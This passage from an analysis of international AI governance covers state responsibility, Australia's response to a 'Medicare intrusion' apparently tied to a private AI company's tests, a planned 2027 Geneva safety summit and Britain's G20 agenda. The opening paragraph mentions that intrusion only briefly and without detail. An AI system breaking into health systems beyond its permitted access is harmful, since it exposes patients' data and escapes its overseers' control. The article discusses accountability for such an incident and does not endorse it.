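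This restraint is a setback for anyone who wants states to answer for developers, because customary law depends partly on what governments claim from each other. The Medicare intrusion was an early chance for Australia to apply its 2021 position on due diligence to a private AI company. Even a polite diplomatic note asking what the United States had done to supervise such tests would have been state practice of the kind that Penelope Ridings has asked governments to send her for the International Law Commission. Australia's plans will instead add to the evidence that governments expect the company to take responsibility.

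### The meetings of 2027

The next summit in the series that began at Bletchley Park in 2023 takes place in Geneva in June 2027. LaForge and Orr want the middle powers to arrive with a joint safety agenda and clear red lines for frontier development. They expect agreement to be difficult, but point to nuclear safety, pandemic preparedness and climate policy as fields where collective action has worked. Red lines would also provide the rules that any clause on state responsibility needs.

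Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to put AI at the top of the G20's agenda and to advance international standards, drawing on the work of Britain's AI Security Institute. The United States and China, the two governments that signed neither the Call nor the Paris declaration, both belong to the G20. Because the group works by consensus, either could block any sentence about cross-border harm in a British draft.
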